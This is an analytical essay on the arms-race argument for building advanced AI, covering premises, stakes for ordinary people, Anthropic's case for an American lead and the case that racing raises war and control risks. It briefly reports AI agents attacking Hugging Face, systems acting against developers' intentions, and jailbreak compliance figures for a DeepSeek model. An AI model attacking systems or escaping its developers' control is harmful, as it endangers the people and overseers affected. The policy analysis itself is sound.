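# The arms-race argument for building advanced AI, and what it means for ordinary people

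## The argument and its premises

The arms-race argument is that we must build advanced AI quickly because a rival will build it anyway, and the rival's lead would be worse than ours. American officials use it against proposals to slow AI development, usually with China as the rival. AI companies use it too, often with another company as the rival. Nearly everyone will live with the result of a contest that few people take part in, so the argument also raises the question of what difference the winner makes to ordinary people.

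Advanced AI usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do at least as well as they can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Ordinary people, or non-elites, are people in any country who neither own a significant share of AI companies nor hold power over states or armies. A nurse in Ohio and a delivery driver in Chengdu both belong to this group.

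In American government texts from the autumn of 2026, "super intelligence" can simply mean AI. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that his government would replace the word "artificial" with "super", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. He then signed an executive order, quoted by Jowi Morales in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), telling the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* page now calls the AI Action Plan of 2025 an "SI" plan. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports that people in the industry still reserve the term for AI that surpasses humans at every skill, but an American official who speaks of leading in super intelligence may mean only today's chatbots.

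### Two examples and four premises

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave the government version of the argument at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He suggested that the large American defence budget would then fail to protect the country. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him rejecting a slower pace: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

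Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the argument to companies when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. It announced the new version, 3.0, on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the policy, Anthropic considers what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them. It concludes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. The rival in this passage is any developer less careful than Anthropic, whatever its country. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the reasoning as a collective action problem, because the level of catastrophic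 risk depends on what all the leading developers do and one company's restraint may achieve little alone.

Both statements leave out steps. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will build AGI whatever we do.
2. If we hold back, they will lead.
3. Their lead would be worse for us than our own.
4. Racing lowers that danger by more than it adds others.

So we should build fast.

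Premise 1 claims that China is building AI and would carry on in the same way if the United States slowed down. In remarks that NDTV Profit presented alongside Bessent's, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He gave this as the reason for China's commitment to AI. If he is right, China's pace depends partly on what the United States does, which counts against the words "whatever we do", even though an American could take the same remark as proof that China will not stop. Gao was not announcing government policy, and his remark settles little.

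Premise 2 depends on what "lead" means. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would lead on, by how much and for how long. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds no good account of how having a slightly better model would produce military domination. A country's advances can also reach its rivals. On the day Bessent spoke, US agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of data that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, The Straits Times reported. In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, Elgan (2026) argues that AI advances spread across borders wherever they begin. To the extent that he is right, a faster American programme also speeds up the Chinese one.

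Premise 4 compares the danger of a rival's lead with the dangers that racing creates. Mateusz, a researcher at the group Convergence Analysis, lists three dangers of racing. One is loss of control, where AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. Another is war between the rivals, perhaps started by the side that expects to lose the race. The third is concentration of power, where a few people can make decisions for everyone else without needing their consent or cooperation. He observes that people usually debate only whether racing is America's best bet, and take for granted that AI could give a state world domination, that the United States could get such AI soon enough, and that American domination would be good.

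The conclusion "build fast" is also vague. It can mean refusing to pause alone, keeping pace with the rival, or going as fast as possible. Anthropic's passage supports only the first. Someone can accept the first, as Bauschard does for the United States, and still reject going as fast as possible.

### Who "we" are

The meaning of "we" changes between the premises. In premises 1 and 2, "we" means the people who can speed up or hold back: a government, or the board and owners of a company. In premise 3, "us" means everyone who would suffer under a rival's lead, which in Bessent's version is the American population. The dangers in premise 4 affect people in every country, most of whom have no part in the decision. The conclusion is addressed to the few who decide. The argument holds for everyone else only if their interests match the interests of those few, and none of the four premises establishes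 this.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made a similar point in Time in 2023. She wrote that the "we" who must race usually means researchers in the West, or even those in a particular company. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune. She compares AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully, and the ice may break under all of them.

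A small calculation shows how much can turn on whose stakes count. Let *p* be the amount by which racing lowers the chance of a rival's lead, and *q* the amount by which it raises the chance of a catastrophe. Let *R* be what a given person would lose under the rival's lead, and *C* what that person would lose in the catastrophe. Racing is good for that person if

*p* × *R* > *q* × *C*.

As an invented example, suppose that *p* is 30 percentage points, *q* is 5, and the catastrophe would kill everyone, which counts as a loss of 100 for each person. A senior official, who would lose office and influence under a rival's lead, might put *R* at 50. For the official, racing then prevents an expected loss of 15 and adds one of 5. A wage earner who expects much the same job and rent under either leader might put *R* at 10, so racing prevents an expected loss of 3 and adds one of 5. The two can therefore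 agree about every probability and still disagree about racing. A wage earner who expected invasion or conscription would put *R* far higher. We need evidence to tell whether ordinary people's stakes really are small, and the word "us" tends to obscure that need.

Some of the burdens already fall unevenly. In a report carried by The Straits Times, Bloomberg interpreted Bessent's remarks as aimed at Americans upset about large data centres near their homes. Protesters worry mainly about higher utility bills and noise, according to Tom's Hardware. A Common Dreams opinion article, *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only people earning $200,000 or more thought AI did more good than bad in daily life. The poll cannot settle premise 3, because it measures opinions of AI at home rather than what people would lose under a Chinese lead.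 But it gives reason to doubt that Americans already see themselves as one side that would share the gains.

### States and companies

The company version of the argument is older than the current rivalry with China, at least inside OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. His email contains all the argument's premises in outline, with an American company as the feared winner.

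A government can address the company version of the argument by binding every company on its territory to the same rules, so that a careful developer that slows down need not lose ground to a careless one. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, so addressing the state version would require an agreement between them and some means of checking it. A company that resists domestic rules therefore has reason to point to a foreign rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who warned the US Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions on areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The article also quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America on Washington's habits: "attach the word China to anything and you can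 get it done". It acknowledges that some people who make the argument believe it. People with an interest in an argument can still be right, so the companies' motives are a reason to check the premises but do not refute them.

By September 2026 several leading developers were urging Washington to regulate them, and Vice President JD Vance answered that this felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*. When asked about a pause, he pointed to China. The argument that a country must keep up with its rivals can therefore block rules that would resolve the race between companies.

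### A race or a lasting contest

The harm from a rival's lead depends on how long the lead would last. In a race with a finish line, the winner gains a permanent advantage, whereas in a lasting contest the leader has better products or weapons only until others copy them and catch up. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nearly all technologies lead to a lasting contest. Edison grew rich from electricity, and Benz and Ford from cars, but the balance of power among nations did not change, and every developed country now has both technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly less stealthy planes, but when it built the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs. Alexander groups AI with stealth bombers because a country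 two years behind still has a model, though a somewhat worse one.

He allows one exception, a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves its own intelligence so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But he expects that the builders would lose control of such a system, because nobody could test and correct one version before the next appeared. This makes it hard to argue for racing while dismissing the worry about control. Coming second does little harm if AI is an ordinary technology, and winning matters most in a fast takeoff, when haste is also most dangerous.

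Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril, takes the finish-line view. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026) sets out his reasoning. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could build missiles faster. But better AI helps to build still better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up. Alexander was sceptical of this mechanism because computing power often seemed to limit progress, but he wrote before GPT-5 was released, so his doubt needs fresh evidence. Alexander's point about control does not depend on that doubt and applies most strongly if Brose is right.

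AI could also fall between an ordinary technology and a takeoff. A two-year lead could still decide a war fought in those two years, and Alexander concedes that AI might tip "a badly timed war". Elgan quotes Senator Chris Coons warning of harms of this kind, including stronger Chinese weapons and more cyberattacks on American industry. Such harms are serious, but a government can weigh them against the dangers of haste, whereas Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" rules out any such weighing.

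The prize for winning the race is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz argues that being much stronger than an opponent falls well short of such an advantage, since the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker enemies, and China is not far weaker. The comparison is limited because those wars were attempts to decide who governed a country, and a state might dominate a rival by disarming it without governing it.

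In a lasting contest, being first matters less than putting the technology to use. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests on a CFR podcast that the outcome may depend more on which country uses AI across its economy than on which builds the smartest model. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead in frontier models at only two to three months and says China is probably ahead in spreading AI through industry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on Interesting Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), finds it hard to call the rivalry a race because the two countries want different things from AI. American officials mix the idea of a race with that of a lasting contest. The government's *AI Action Plan* website describes a race for "global dominance", but the prizes it names are global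 standards and economic and security benefits, which a country can win and later lose.

### From Sputnik to 2026

The Cold War is the model for the arms-race argument. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1 in 1957, Americans treated a satellite the size of a beach ball as proof that they were falling behind (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence officials and contractors began raising the same concern, and the Pentagon's yearly budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

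For several years, "race" could still mean ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the shift towards military competition to 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both essays described an AI lead that would give democracies military superiority. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that prompted talk in the Senate of a "Sputnik moment". By September 2026, Trump was telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins".

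Chinese officials have their own version of the argument. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) says the Chinese government has warned in writing that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, but still puts catching up with the United States first. When Trump and Xi Jinping prepared to continue their talks on AI in Shenzhen that November, each government could cite the other as its reason for not slowing down.

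### Three views of the argument

People who accept the argument hold that a democracy must lead, because an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI would threaten freedom at home and abroad. Others reply that racing defeats its own purpose because it pushes the rival to race too and leaves less time for safety, and that premises 1 and 4 therefore both fail. Another objection, to premise 3, is that if a few owners control AI and no longer need anyone else's work, their nationality may matter less to ordinary people than the concentration of ownership.

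These views differ on questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether rivalry forces each side to build, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, or whether both could hold back if they trusted each other enough. How states and companies have behaved is relevant evidence, especially what happened when one of them slowed down. For ordinary people, much depends on how much the political system of whoever owns the AI would change their daily lives. Much also depends on their bargaining power, the ability to win concessions because rulers or owners need their work, taxes, votes or military service, and on whether the race itself makes it harder to share the gains.

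## The case that democracies must stay ahead

In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, one of the fullest statements of the view that a democracy must lead in AI. It compares two possible futures, one in which the United States is well ahead of China and one in which the two are nearly level. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gives the reasoning at greater length in four essays from the same year. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work, and around the Paris AI summit in early 2025, Anthropic urged democracies to make sure they led.

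Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI may amount to what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It says its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which controls the Chinese state, not with the Chinese people. It describes a lasting contest rather than a race. It argues mainly for premise 3, that the rival's lead would be worse than our own.

### Repression without enforcers

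A dictator needs police officers, soldiers, censors and informers to watch or arrest millions of people, and they sometimes refuse, warn the victims or change sides. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people often have "limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". AI systems that carried out the orders themselves would remove that limit, a result Anthropic calls automated repression.

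Amodei describes four tools. Armed drones could follow every citizen and put down protest without soldiers. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly. A personal AI assistant with years of data on someone could shape that person's opinions. An AI adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to combine the drones, the surveillance and the propaganda.

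Anthropic's main evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. State security agencies there have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and Anthropic says that people alone could not have achieved repression on that scale. This supports the claim that AI extends the reach of human enforcers. But the argument depends on AI being able to replace them, which Xinjiang does not show because human officers still ran the system.

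Amodei expects that even if several governments had powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each could still oppress its own population, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks this may be the default outcome inside China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

### Weapons, markets and rules

A model that writes software well can also find flaws in it, so a lead in AI can quickly become a lead in espionage and sabotage. Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. With the model's help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. The order matters because defenders who find a flaw first can repair it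 before attackers exploit it.

Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a state that sets 10 million AI geniuses to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones and 10 million on weapons research. He writes that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

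One reply is that nuclear weapons would deter conquest however good the other side's drones were. Amodei answers that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes this may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence.

This answers only part of Bauschard's complaint that nobody explains how a slightly better model produces military domination. Mythos Preview suggests that a lead of months can matter in cyber operations, but domination would need a lead of years. Amodei and Brose think AI that helps build better AI could create such a lead. Anthropic adds that a company with more compute (the chips and processing used to train and run models) can run more experiments and so discover better methods. If this feedback proves weak, the AI contest will look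 more like the one over stealth bombers.

Anthropic also holds that the political system in which the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules for its use everywhere. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that the leading country "will shape the 21st-century global order". This influence would come partly through markets. Anthropic fears a future in which Huawei and Alibaba fill poorer countries with cheap data centres running slightly weaker Chinese models, giving Beijing a hold over the economies that depend on them. A country that builds the best model could still fall behind if it spreads AI through its own economy too slowly or sells too little of it abroad.

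The claim that selling a technology lets a country set its norms is the least developed part of the case. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and agrees on common safety rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that rich countries designed without them, and that democracies weaken their claim to legitimacy when they write rules to exclude others. Amodei would admit any country that meets the coalition's standards and hopes the whole world would eventually join, but the founding members would still have set those standards.

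### Why the size of the lead matters

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly because that would allow more time.

When two rival countries are level in AI, a company that spends months testing a model may fall behind, and a government that requires the tests may fear handing the lead to the other country. Anthropic expects that companies on both sides would then release models without prudent safety measures, and that governments would delay regulation. Suppose American developers spend an extra six months on safety work while Chinese developers carry on. A three-month American lead would become a three-month deficit, but an 18-month lead would still leave the Americans a year ahead.

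Anthropic's two scenarios apply this reasoning to 2028. In one, the United States has cut off China's access to American chips and models, and China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left the gaps in its restrictions open, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains more from them because its army and industry adopt them faster. Anthropic presents the scenarios as illustrations of what policy could bring about, not as forecasts.

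It also doubts that Chinese developers would be as careful if they were in the lead. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run these open-weight models and strip out the safeguards.

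Those figures are about misuse by people, so they are weak evidence about who would better control a very capable system. The most serious failure of control that Amodei cites, a swarm of AI agents attacking the company Hugging Face in July 2026, involved OpenAI's agents.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well. An American slowdown of that length would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for. The United States could slow down that much and stay ahead only if China slowed down too, either by agreement or for lack of chips.

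Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Its main argument is that a country with a large lead has more leverage, because it has more to offer or withhold in trade as well as in AI. A large lead would also let American negotiators offer some restraint without fearing that China would immediately overtake them. But a government that is far behind may see a proposal to slow down together as an attempt to keep it behind, and leverage alone does not remove that suspicion.

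Amodei's view of such talks has shifted. In January he called himself generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI. He thought biological weapons might be an exception, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. By September, his three-step plan included coordination with authoritarian governments, although he warned that their compliance would be hard to verify.

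### Chips and copying

Anthropic asks Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to stop Chinese companies copying American models, and to promote the use of American AI at home and abroad. The United States already bans the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but Anthropic lists several ways round the ban. Smugglers bring chips into China, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. American law restricts chip sales but not remote use, so Chinese companies can train models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

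The copying works by distillation. A company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American developer, collects answers from the developer's model and trains its own model on them. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and wants developers to share information about it with each other and the government.

Some critics say chip controls push China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main programmes to do this years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Other critics expect Chinese developers to make up for scarce chips with cleverer methods. Anthropic answers that finding such methods also takes a great deal of compute.

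Tighter controls slow China down without requiring Americans to go faster, so someone can support them and still want a slower American programme, as Amodei does. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him, in the September essay, as saying that a large lead over autocracies would provide "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, since it sells models that Chinese companies might otherwise copy or undercut.

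### The race to the top

Companies that make this case also have to explain why people who fear AI should build it. Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way. He argues that humanity will lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian powers will get the technology if careful people refuse to build it, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

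Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition can spread safety practices. When a company adopts a practice that attracts staff, customers or good press, competitors copy it. He stresses that this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the opposite danger, that the least careful developers set the pace, and Amodei thinks both forces are real. His evidence that competition spreads safety practices is largely his own experience of hiring, so the strength of this effect is hard to judge.

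Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that by leading it also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He adds that a company can also set a good example from second place, as Amodei acknowledges. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects more broadly that Amodei treats the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to take part in it.

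In the November essay, Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons why it would be undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The reason about authoritarian states applies only if they carry on while democracies stop, so it does not count against a pause that both sides kept to and could verify. According to TechRadar, the September essay briefly considers a global pause and calls an agreement on one unlikely. Much of Amodei's argument against pausing therefore depends on his doubt that China would agree to stop and could be held to it.

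He proposes pacing instead: slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, and the law would limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

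Amodei's proposal invites suspicion because his company could benefit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. The same suspicion applies to the claim that careful companies should be at the front, because Amodei runs a company that would qualify.

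### Coming second as the main danger

Trump and Bessent also want the United States to stay ahead, but they see coming second as the main danger, as in Bessent's warning of "no day after tomorrow". Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without naming any, and that he suggested winning would itself help with the risks.

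A day later Trump went further, saying in Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. In a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he dismissed the idea of robots taking over the world as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

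For Amodei, a lead is useful partly because it gives developers time to be careful. Trump's version gives no reason to use a lead that way, since slowing down brings China closer. Sam Altman took Amodei's side that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If haste adds no danger, premise 4 is easy to satisfy and Trump's conclusion follows from the other three premises. But Anthropic argues for a large lead on the assumption that close competition makes developers careless.

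David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told companies worried about their own models to slow down and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of seeking rules that would protect them from newer rivals. His advice fits poorly with the arms-race argument. If one company can hold back while others continue, companies are under less pressure from competition than they claim, and supporters of the argument would still have to show that competition between states is different.

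### What the case promises ordinary people

Supporters argue that staying ahead would protect ordinary people in democracies from a foreign state that could hack their hospitals, defeat their armies or spread automated repression. They also point to possible gains. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in his January essay he suggests that economies might grow by 10 to 20% a year.

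An American lead would not deliver these gains by itself. Amodei warns of an economy stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality. He proposes insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He would also use trade policy and shared medical approvals to bring the benefits to poorer countries. Governments would have to pass laws to do all of this, either while winning the lead or afterward. For the wage earner in the earlier calculation, the protection raises *R*, the loss under a rival's lead, but the promised income raises *R* only if an American victory makes those laws more likely.

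A democratic lead would do less for ordinary people in China. Amodei writes that they are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and have no voice in what their government does. Yet even in Anthropic's good scenario, China obtains AI as capable as the American models of 2028 within about two years. A lead of that size would only delay automated repression there. To prevent it, the United States and its allies would have to keep the most capable AI out of the CCP's hands indefinitely, or persuade the Chinese government to accept limits. Amodei hopes for an international taboo on using AI for repression, and suggests treating the worst cases as crimes against humanity.

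### The same tools in other hands

If drones and surveillance software let a dictator repress people without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, they let an elected president do the same.

Amodei accepts that democracies could misuse AI too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the actors whose misuse he fears most, with the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs to fight infection but which can also attack the body. Laws and customs normally stop a democracy from turning its army and intelligence services on its own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round those safeguards. He notes that some democracies are already letting the safeguards erode.

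Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home outright. He argues that existing law may not be enough, because it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could turn the recordings into a map of citizens' loyalties. Autonomous weapons are harder to rule out because democracies need them for defence, so he wants more than a handful of people to have a "finger on the button". In the June essay, he also proposes banning the use of such weapons against Americans and suggests that courts or a legal panel might hold an off switch.

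The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that the state appears in Amodei's argument both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. Amodei can reply that China's government already uses AI surveillance against its citizens, whereas an American president would have to get past courts, elections and a free press. That difference favours an American lead only while those checks hold. They may also be too slow, since Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act, while powerful AI may be only a year or two away. The policies that Anthropic recommends in *2028* would build the lead but do not limit what the American government may do with it.

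AI companies pose a related danger. Amodei writes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they control the models and data centres and could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users. By June he doubted that it was safe to entrust such powerful AI entirely to either governments or companies, and wanted checks on both. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei says the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

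## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

People who oppose racing can agree with Amodei and Bessent that superintelligence may come soon, that it could let one state dominate the rest, and that Chinese domination would be terrible. They object mainly to premise 4, because they think a country that races makes the outcomes it fears more likely.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions taken from people who want to race. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is bad even for the likely winner. It counts a country as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else, so a country can invest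 heavily in AI without racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that races, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of AI.

### Losing the lead

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they think American talk of a race could persuade it to try. The United States would then have helped to create a competitor, and it might lose the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing could wrongly convince China that the two countries cannot both hold back.

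A lead is also hard to keep, because spies working for a powerful state could steal a model's trained parameters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of security on which only the top level protects against the most determined state operations, and report that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. Even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. If Chinese spies can steal American models, American spending on speed also helps the Chinese programme. Better security might prevent this, and even without it a lead could last for months. The risk of theft therefore weakens the argument for racing most when the goal is a permanent advantage.

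Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States. If American secrets leak, China can keep pace, but if they don't, China may decide that only force can stop the American programme.

### From defence to war

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own defence look threatening to another, which responds in kind. An invented example shows how this could happen with AI:

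1. American officials fear Chinese cyberattacks. They fund a large secret programme to build an AI that can find and repair weaknesses in military networks.
2. Chinese officials notice the new data centres and the researchers who have stopped publishing. They reason that an AI able to find weaknesses in American networks could find them in Chinese ones, and might also locate China's missile submarines.
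3. They cannot check what Washington intends, and a promise from this president would not bind the next. They plan for the worst, start a secret programme of their own and send spies to copy the American one.
4. American officials discover the spies and the programme. They take both as proof that China wanted domination all along, and they shorten safety tests to go faster.
5. Each government now fears that the other will soon be able to disarm it. Whichever is behind has a reason to attack before it is too late.

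Neither government in the example wants to dominate the other, but real statements give each side more reason for fear. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope, in his 2024 essay, that "robust military superiority" would lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official could read the phrase as a plan for his own government's collapse. Trying to hold a rival back can have the same effect as trying to get ahead. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies risk triggering a conflict and undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety. This is a problem for Anthropic's case for chip controls, which Beijing may see as hostile.

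The argument that racing could lead to war depends on nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is safe as long as its enemies believe it could strike back after an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could remove that ability, China or Russia would have a rational motive to attack American data centres or chip factories before the work was finished. The attacker might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might hide its programme, but its size would make that very hard. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time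 for safety.

This reasoning assumes that leaders understand the stakes as the theory describes them. But Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They would worry more if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

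War could also start without a government deciding to stop its rival's programme. As armies automate, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might let AI control the launch of its nuclear weapons. Governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they would win. These risks do not require superintelligence, which makes them more plausible than a strike on data centres.

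Sarah Kreps takes the opposite view of speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead and states can easily misjudge each other. Faster development would shorten that period. But this would make states safer only if they could tell when it had ended, and according to *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, they may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. Faster development would also leave less time to negotiate.

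### Losing control

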